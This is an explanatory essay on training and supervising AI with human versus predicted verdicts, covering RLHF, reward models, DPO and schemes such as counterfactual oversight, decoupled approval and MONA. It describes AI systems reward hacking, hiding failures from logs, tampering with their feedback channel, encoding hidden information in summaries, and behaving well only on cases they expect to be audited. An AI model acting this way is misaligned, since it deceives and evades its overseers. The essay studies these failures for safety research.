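# Training and overseeing AI on predicted rather than actual human verdicts

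## Human verdicts, predicted verdicts and how models are trained on them

Companies that build AI chatbots first train a model to continue text from a very large body of writing, then train it to favour answers that people would approve of. The later stage uses verdicts, which are judgements that an answer is good or bad, or better than another. A verdict can come from a person who has read the answer, or from a second model that estimates what such a person would say. The same choice arises after training, when a person or a model has to approve what an AI system is about to do.

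Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. A contractor working for the developer reads and marks the chatbot's answer. Her mark is an *expressed verdict*, meaning a verdict that a person gave on that particular answer. During training, the chatbot then writes a million more answers that the contractor never sees. A model fitted to earlier marks from her and her colleagues scores each of them instead. Those scores are *predicted verdicts*, and any model that supplies them is a *predictor*.

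### Why prediction took over

Developers turned to prediction mainly because people are slow and expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns reward. Such training can take thousands of hours of play, and they judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person supply the reward throughout. So they asked contractors to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a model to the comparisons, and used that model to supply the reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

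Text takes longer to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and reported that their training data took "thousands of labeler hours". If the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took a little under two minutes. At that pace, a million verdicts would take about 31,000 hours, or some fifteen years of full-time work for one person.

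Human comparisons are also slow to collect, whereas a predictor returns scores immediately and in any quantity. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes a small contract for human comparisons as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early deliveries are often wasted. The model keeps changing during this time, and comparisons help most when they concern answers from the current model or a closely related one.

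For years, the predictor was trained on human ratings. In his lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert dates the wider use of model-written training data to the arrival of models as strong as GPT-4. AI verdicts have not fully replaced human ones. Academic work finds that AI-generated comparisons perform about as well as human ones, according to the RLHF Book, but the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI verdicts went into the latest models.

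### Four arrangements

Developers have four ways of turning human judgement into a signal, and each puts a further step between the person and the output.

The simplest method uses each verdict only to learn about the output that was judged. A person approves or rejects an action, or presses a button and the system counts the press as reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes how Cobot, a software agent in an online text world called LambdaMOO, fed people's reactions into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as reward, with no explicit model of the people behind them. The closest equivalent for chatbots is the thumbs-up button, since some algorithms can learn from single approvals and disapprovals. One drawback is that the system learns nothing from an output nobody judged.

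Developers fit a *reward model* to people's ratings or comparisons of outputs, then use it to score outputs that nobody has seen. Knox and Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, built TAMER, an early system that acted on modelled human reward. A trainer watched an agent play Tetris and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. From the key presses, TAMER learned to estimate the reward the trainer would give for each possible action in a given state of the game, and at each step it took the action with the highest estimate. It updated its estimates only when the trainer pressed a key, because silence could mean that the trainer had stopped paying attention or left. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers gave no feedback after the fifth game, and their agents continued to play using only predicted verdicts.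 Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, which would make a predictor fitted to early feedback out of date.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for reward models. With a reward model, the user no longer has to judge every interaction, and developers can check separately whether the reward model captures what the user wants and whether the *policy* (the model being trained) does what the reward model scores highly.

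With an *AI judge*, people write criteria and a language model grades outputs against them, so no person has to rate the outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4 was an early case. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes classifiers, built from GPT-4 itself, that served as reward models by checking outputs against human-written rules. Training on labels or scores from an AI is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how any mismatch affects the policy. The judge will usually have been trained partly on human ratings, but the people who gave them were rating other outputs and may have had other criteria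 in mind.

In *self-critique*, the policy judges or revises its own answers against written principles, and developers train it on the results, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A gap in the model's knowledge can then make both the answer and the verdict on it wrong.

A capable judge with clear criteria may well predict people's verdicts better than a reward model fitted to a few hundred hurried ratings, even though the judge is further removed from people. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, human labels are usually noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Manning says that many developers send hard or sensitive cases to people and leave most cases to AI. Paul Christiano has proposed a different mixture, consulting a human at random times and relying on predictions the rest of the time.

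### The standard pipeline already trains on predictions

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the method behind most chatbots. Despite its name, the reward in its standard form comes from predicted human verdicts, not from people directly. The proportions of human and predicted verdicts are clearest in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

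About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons. For the final step, reinforcement learning, the team used another 31,000 prompts "without any human labels". The tuned GPT-3 answered prompts 256,000 times, and the reward model scored every answer.

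So the last and longest step used only predicted verdicts. The reward model also had to score somewhat unfamiliar answers, since most of the comparisons it was trained on concerned answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Even so, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

People supply comparisons, while a reward model gives each answer a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

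P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to another. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

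Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices move the scores most.

The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise around it. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. A model that doesn't account for this predicts a blend of its raters' verdicts and can end up badly matched to the population it is meant to serve. Christiano and colleagues made a modest allowance for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap in quality, which caps any predicted preference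 at 95%.

### Drift, selection and the limits of a score

If the policy simply pursued the highest score, it would soon produce answers unlike anything the reward model had seen. Developers therefore charge it for drifting from the starting model. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so an answer that had become a thousand times likelier than at the start lost about 0.14 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It deters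 the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned.

The KL penalty restrains the policy without making the reward model more accurate. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Overoptimisation* means training so hard against a predictor that the predicted score rises while actual quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. In its reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty raised the predicted score for a given amount of drift but produced no measurable gain in the gold score.

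The useful amount of drift seems to depend on how many verdicts people gave. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits performance to the square root of the smaller of log(M) and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. Constant factors aside, drift beyond log(M) brings no further improvement. Doubling the useful drift would then require squaring the number of comparisons, say from ten thousand to a hundred million. A large reward model supplied the comparisons in these experiments, so they did not test whether the law holds for the inconsistent verdicts of real raters.

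A developer can also use a predictor without training the policy. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This too is a form of drift, because the answers users see no longer follow the model's original distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites log(n) − (n−1)/n as an upper bound on the divergence from that distribution, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256.

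A reward model's errors can do large damage even when they are small on average, because picking the highest-scoring answer favours errors that raise the score. If best-of-n compares a hundred equally good answers, and the reward model scores them with small random errors, it picks the answer with the largest error in its favour. Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search over many more answers, and can find errors that are large and systematic.

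### Direct preference optimisation

A popular alternative appears to do without prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no scoring of fresh answers. The method, DPO for short, rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

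r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The formula then gives the probability of a person's choice entirely in terms of the policy, and DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices probable. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times more likely while leaving the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the implied gap in reward is 0.1 × log(20), or 0.30. That gap corresponds to a 57% chance that a person chooses the preferred answer.

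If people made the comparisons, every verdict that enters DPO is one that someone expressed. But training also makes the policy a predictor of verdicts. The quantity β log[π/π₀] scores every possible answer, including the great majority that nobody ever compared, and the policy's behaviour on those answers follows from that score. Rafailov and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of the DPO family share reward models' weakness of overoptimisation, and that the curve already used for explicit reward models fitted the results well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. DPO therefore belongs somewhere between using verdicts directly and using a reward model.

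### Prediction error and verdict error

A predicted verdict can be wrong in two ways. *Prediction error* is the difference between the predicted verdict and the one the person expressed. *Verdict error* is the difference between that expressed verdict and the person's *considered verdict*, the one she would give with enough time and information.

In the earlier question about medicines, the answer is fluent and confident but omits a dangerous interaction. The contractor, who is not a pharmacist, gives it 7 out of 10. With an afternoon and a reference book, she would have given it 3, so the verdict error is +4. The reward model predicts 6, so its prediction error is −1 and the score that trains the policy is 3 points too high. A better predictor, one that predicted 7, would have made the score 4 points too high.

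Both errors appear in the early work on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project where labellers and researchers had different ideas of quality, and the trained model wrote summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. If the researchers' view was closer to the considered one, this was verdict error. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers closer instruction and regular feedback, and these labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The other error appeared in the new reward model, which favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model chose the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

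Prediction errors and rater errors also need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons reduces prediction error, but slowly. In the same study, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. More comparisons don't correct a mistake that most raters share, because even a perfect predictor would reproduce it. Sometimes raters lack information that they couldn't get by being more careful. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

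### What each kind of evidence can show

Agreement figures measure only prediction error. InstructGPT's reward model matched the choices of the labellers it learned from 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is encouraging about the predictor but doesn't show whether the labellers were right. A predictor that is accurate on a fixed set of answers also may not stay accurate once a model is trained on its predictions. Liu and colleagues stress that optimisation pushes the model towards the answers the predictor was trained on least.

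Training experiments get closer to the practical question because they compare the finished policies, but the final judge is their weak point. If hurried raters or another AI judge decide which policy is better, the comparison will not reveal errors that the judge shares with the training signal. Experiments that optimise hard against a predictor often treat a gold model's verdicts as the truth, so they can measure prediction error exactly but leave out verdict error. To detect verdict error, a study needs to check the raters' verdicts, for example against known correct answers or verdicts made with more time.

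Company reports cover large numbers of real users, but the company decides what to publish, and other changes to a product can obscure the effect of a new training signal. A controlled trial can isolate that effect, at least for the people and tasks in it. Researchers can use theoretical arguments to identify what a policy would gain by gaming a given target, including through behaviour too rare or too advanced for current experiments to detect. Who should be responsible for a verdict that no person gave is a legal and ethical question, and a high agreement rate does little to settle it.

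## Arguments about what each target rewards

### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano's proposal to consult people at random times and otherwise rely on predictions is called a "human in the counterfactual loop". For example, a system that buys and sells assets might need approval for a purchase. It first tosses a biased coin that has a tiny probability of landing heads (0.001% in Christiano's example). If the coin lands heads, the system gives a person the relevant background and asks her to decide; otherwise it asks nobody. In both cases, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked, because her real answer may arrive long after the decision.

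A system that makes a million decisions a day would need about ten human answers a day. Christiano would not cut that number to zero, because the predictor needs examples to learn from and people forget how to judge if they never do it. He thinks it is easy to keep people in practice, because one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions each day.

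Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, every failure happens either because the predictor got the person's answer wrong or because the person would have made the same mistake. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how often the predictor will be wrong. He adds that predictors never need superhuman ability, so good enough ones will exist by the time AI reaches a broadly human level. That is plausible for the cases a system happens to meet, but less reassuring if the system searches for high-scoring actions, since such a search favours actions the predictor wrongly rates highly.

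He also claims that a predicted human may be better than a real one, because the predicted one can think for longer. A person who approves trades as they happen has seconds for each. If the coin selects her only rarely, she can take days, and the predictor can learn from her slow answers to estimate instantly what she would decide about the other trades, so in effect it aims at her considered verdict. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) pursued the same aim in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, where their examples of slow judgement include medical advice and criminal trials. Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and testing whether an AI or a person better predicts their conclusions. If the AI does, he thinks the case against automating such decisions becomes much weaker.

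### What random sampling guarantees

Developers commonly train a model on labelled data and then deploy it, where it may meet cases unlike the labelled ones. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano reverses the order. The system acts first, and a random draw then selects an *audit sample*, the subset of cases on which someone actually collects a person's verdict as a label. Because any case may become a training case, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, and a system that does well on them must do well on the others too.

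The guarantee covers average behaviour. If one decision in ten million is disastrous, a system that makes a million decisions a day will make about 36 disastrous ones a year. If each decision has a 0.001% chance of being put to a person, the chance that a person is asked about even one of those 36 is roughly 0.04%, and the answer might come too late.

Christiano accepts this limit. In *Low stakes alignment* he restricts the argument to settings where no small number of decisions matters much, and treats catastrophes as a separate problem. His target is a total loss, relative to a system that always acts as intended, that grows no faster than

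ρ × k × √T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a case. Leaving out a constant factor, if ρ is 1 and k is 100, the permitted loss over a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions it falls to 0.01 per decision, because the system keeps correcting itself. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless. The standard proof also needs a mathematical property, convexity, that neural networks lack. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for them, but he has no proof.

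*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same limitation. Its argument for deploying a system depends on continued training, so it fails in settings where a few bad actions would be unacceptable. The paper suggests one possible remedy, which is to apply similar techniques to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

The draw of cases for labelling must also be unpredictable. A system that could foresee which cases people will label could behave well on those and differently elsewhere, and the labels would not reveal the difference. Letting the system influence the labels is just as damaging. Suppose everyone trusts an AI that forecasts share prices. If it forecasts that a company's shares will collapse, the holders sell and the shares collapse, so rewarding accuracy rewards a self-fulfilling prophecy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Good and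 safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns reward only on random occasions when nobody reads its answer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use causal diagrams to show that this works because what people do after reading an answer no longer affects the reward. Predicted verdicts carry a milder version of the risk, since a rater who sees the predicted score before giving her own may drift towards it and so make the prediction more accurate.

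The design is easy to undermine. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if users respond to an unread answer by putting the question to a second oracle, the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* similarly argues that if separate groups each run their own oracle with their own coin, each oracle learns from occasions when people were reading the other oracles' answers.

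In his post, Dai equates Armstrong's scheme with Christiano's. He first thought the scheme ruled out tampering with the reward. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score and the oracle's output could affect that machine. Dai came to think training would have to produce a system that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

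### Persuading people and fooling predictors

A policy trained to maximise expressed verdicts is rewarded for anything that makes people approve, whether good answers, flattery or concealment. If it can alter the record of the verdicts, it can also gain reward that way. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which may gradually change the user into someone easier to satisfy.

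If the reward comes from a fixed predictor, influencing the user does not increase it, because the reward does not depend on her reaction. The policy instead gets more reward by finding outputs that the predictor overrates, including any of a kind that fooled the original raters. If developers later refit the predictor to new verdicts from users, influencing those users increases the reward again.

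A policy can gain more from a predictor's mistakes when it has more options to search. If it can only approve a payment, reject it or refer it to a manager, there are few mistakes to find. But when each option is a plan several paragraphs long, there are so many options that even a very accurate predictor will badly overrate some of them.

Selecting answers by predicted approval can raise predicted approval while lowering actual approval. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an odd type that the predictor scores at 0.99, although people approve of it only 10% of the time. All other answers get 0.80 from the predictor, and people approve of them 80% of the time. With best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers and picks the one with the highest predicted score. If n is 1,000, the chance that at least one answer is odd is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and whenever there is an odd answer,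 one is selected. Predicted approval is therefore 0.63 × 0.99 + 0.37 × 0.80, or about 0.92, while actual approval is 0.63 × 0.10 + 0.37 × 0.80, or about 0.36.

| Answers generated | Chance that at least one is odd | Predicted approval of the chosen answer | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
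| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The predictor is the same in every row. It would look almost perfect if tested on 1,000 ordinary answers, since it would forecast 800 approvals and people would give about 799. If tested on 20 answers, each of which the system had picked from 1,000, it would forecast about 18 approvals and people would give about seven. So it matters that Christiano's coin selects cases after the system has chosen its action. The example is harsher than most real cases, where ordinary answers differ in quality and a little selection usually helps before overoptimisation sets in.

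If the odd type is instead a persuasive wrong answer, people approve of it 99% of the time when they read it at normal speed, but would approve only 10% of the time if they checked it properly. The predictor still scores it at 0.99, which is now accurate. With 1,000 answers, predicted approval and expressed approval are both 0.92, and considered approval is 0.36. Paying people to read all 1,000 answers and pick the best would not help, because they would pick the persuasive one too. Auditing a sample of ordinary verdicts would not reveal the problem either, because finding it would require slower or better-informed checking.

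### When people see only part of what happened

A policy can win undeserved approval just by leaving things out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the person judging it sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean that it skipped a step, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

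Suppose, for illustration, that a skipped step is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values the log at −0.6. Hiding a failure is then rewarded, because it raises the apparent value from −5 to −0.6 while making the real outcome worse. If she puts the chance at 90%, she values the empty log at −5.4, so hiding a failure is no longer rewarded.

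A suspicious user can also reward the wrong behavior. If she takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped a step, the assistant gets more reward for printing long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They call the opposite fault, looking better than one is, *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if a policy looks better to the evaluator than an optimal policy but is actually worse, it must show at least one of the two faults relative to that optimal policy, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The result holds even with unlimited feedback, and it extends to DPO.

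In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what a person believed when she gave her verdict, and applying the verdict to the behaviour she thought she saw. They illustrate this with an early experiment on a simulated robot hand. People watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training then rewards holding the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could reward grasping instead.

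In four toy versions of the software task, with a simulated user, ordinary training never found the best policy and belief-aware training found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the right answer. The learner also knew the user's beliefs exactly, whereas no developer has such knowledge about real people. However, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs do limited harm if the feedback is otherwise informative enough.

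An evaluator's verdicts sometimes don't reveal what she values. Lang and Forré imagine a code reviewer who misses the security flaw in one of the programs she judges and sees no flaw in the others. Her verdicts are equally consistent with disliking flaws and liking them, because no flaw affected her judgments. In their example, her verdict on one more program, with a flaw she does notice, is enough to show which is true. They suggest using large AI models to represent what evaluators believe, but did not try it. This would require predicting the evaluator's beliefs as well as her verdict, and errors in either prediction would affect the policy.

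### Approval-directed agents

Other researchers have tried to remove the reward for influencing people. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that tried to collect high ratings over time might benefit from manipulating Hugh now to raise later ratings. Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate the present action, and Hugh would presumably give manipulation a low rating.

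How Hugh rates actions strongly affects how cautious Arthur is. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should penalise needless caution only slightly. If he gave an unnecessary detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour would have a higher expected rating than crossing, which would still have 0.99.

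Christiano argues that this design fails gracefully. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, but he doesn't pursue a distorted goal against Hugh's resistance. But Arthur can do only what looks good to both Hugh and himself. In chess, for example, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. Giving the imagined Hugh more time and assistants lets Arthur do more, though Christiano warns that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, and he prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

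Christiano also admits that an agent, Arthur, that maximises the approval of its overseer, Hugh, might take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. His answer is to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of a search for actions he would misjudge, so Arthur would not carry one out. Christiano considers the most important follow-up question to be whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed parts inside it.

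### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues turned part of the idea into an algorithm. They consider an agent that can corrupt the channel through which it receives feedback. In each state s, it draws two actions independently from its current policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks the overseer about the second, k. It then updates the policy's parameters θ using only the feedback on k:

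θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d̃ is the approval score the agent receives, which may be corrupted, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes k more probable, so a high score makes the policy choose k more often.

Suppose an agent can do its work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. If feedback always concerns the action just taken, working brings 1 and pressing brings 10, so the agent learns to press. If the agent instead chooses separately which action to take and which to ask about, picking each option half the time, it will have pressed the button half the time whichever option it asks about. The average scores are then 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so working scores higher by one point, the true difference between the overseer's ratings.

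The proof assumes that approval is accurate and that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback on themselves more than on other actions. For example, an assistant could persuade its user that persuading her is helpful. Decoupling also requires people to judge actions that the agent has not taken, which may be harder.

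They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. Movable blocks in the room store the agent's feedback, so it can change the feedback by pushing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 points on the real task. Agents trained on approval of each action they took, with no credit for later rewards, tampered in 18% and earned 13.4. Decoupling raised the score to 13.7 and reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate at which an agent whose feedback was out of reach disturbed the blocks. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging each action by itself.

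Penalising detected tampering failed badly. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. The results are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. These results support the argument about tampering with the feedback channel, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent would learn to persuade its overseer, because no human took part.

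Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related method for longer tasks. In *MONA* (2025), the overseer scores each step by how useful she expects it to be later, and training gives the step no credit for what actually follows. In one test, a language model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the summaries. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. It hid nationality again when the researchers scored each summary by the result a frozen copy of the model reached with it. In this test, a forecast made without seeing the result was the safer training signal. But MONA doesn't protect against a single misleading step, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that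 the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action.

They also expect MONA to miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned approval in the simplest of their settings, a grid where an agent can block a camera and score twice. With his best learned overseer, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original work used about a million. The agents had mostly not learned the task, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

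### Byrnes's reassessment

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. IDA (Iterated Distillation and Amplification) is Christiano's programme for building such agents, in which a person working with AI assistants helps train a stronger AI, and the process repeats. Byrnes thinks IDA's algorithms would not work very well, but he keeps the underlying intuition, which he takes from an analysis by Abram Demski. The intuition is that a supervisor would rate a plan to brainwash her as terrible now but excellent once it had been carried out, so the agent should use her present verdict.

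Two difficulties remain. First, an agent might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model has to judge them in the supervisor's place, and Byrnes asks what happens when the model's verdicts differ from hers. This is prediction error under heavy search, as in the best-of-1,000 example. Second, an AI inventing new nanotechnology will consider ideas that the supervisor has never heard of, and a model of her present judgement can't assess them.

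Byrnes finds an encouraging parallel in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking he is honest, but the thought of what Hugh would say about the trick deters him. Byrnes takes this to show that an intelligent mind can be motivated by imagined approval without scheming to get actual approval. He concedes that Alex might trick Hugh anyway if other motives were stronger, and says he has no plan for building an AI that works this way. One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Christiano's coin would provide some correction, since a real person occasionally answers, but only on questions she can judge.

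## Measured agreement between predictions and people, and how to correct it

To measure prediction error, researchers collect people's verdicts on a fixed set of answers, run the predictor on the same answers and count how often the two match. The fair baseline is how often people agree with each other, which was only about 73% of the time for InstructGPT's labellers.

### How often predictions match people

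The best-known figure for how often AI judges agree with people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Researchers still rely on this result. For example, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites it to support having a model grade answers to questions about meetings.

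Newer figures vary widely by task. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between generated images with those of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images and text. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reward models against preferences in a public dataset of chatbot answers. Two other studies compared people and models against a common reference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used high-quality raters' labels of whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers.

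| Predictor and task | Predictor's match with the reference | One person's match | Majority vote's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of images, two datasets | 83% and 93% | – | – |
| Three small reward models on chatbot answers | 66%, 74% and 82% | – | – |
| AI rater with web search on factual accuracy | 87.7% | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-mini on questions with known answers | 68.9% | 43.5% | 49.9% |

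The agreement figures for images are probably too high. Pham and colleagues first ranked the pairs with a reward model called PickScore and kept the top 5,000 from each dataset, which removed many ambiguous pairs.

The fact-checking figures are also relevant to verdict error. The 475 people whom Jain and colleagues recruited online matched the high-quality labels less often than the AI rater did, and those labels are presumably closer to considered verdicts than the recruits' ratings are. A reward model that predicted the recruits' ratings perfectly would therefore have been a worse guide to accuracy than the AI rater.

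Consistency alone can make a predictor agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it judges no better than they do. Suppose that on every pair of answers 70% of people prefer the shorter one. Two people picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A predictor that always chooses the shorter answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, and with the majority vote of three people 78% of the time.

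Agreement can also be high by chance when most answers are good. If people approve 90% of answers, a judge that approved 90% of them at random would still match people 82% of the time. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, for any agreement rate from 50% to just short of 100%, there are cases like this where the judge's average is exactly right but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

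Some published figures for agreement with people partly measure agreement with a model's labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge on 54 code directories, of which human experts had scored 15. A model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. Fine scoring scales can also mislead. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes a benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that GPT-4 distinguished only three levels of quality.

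### Errors that point the same way

Many of an AI judge's errors are systematic, so averaging does not cancel them as it largely does random errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 work on GPT-4, which found that judges favoured longer answers, answers listed first and answers from models similar to themselves. Other work cited by Dorner and colleagues found that judges preferred answers containing lists, regardless of quality. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gives weight to consistent style and sense when judging images, while people care more about photographic realism.

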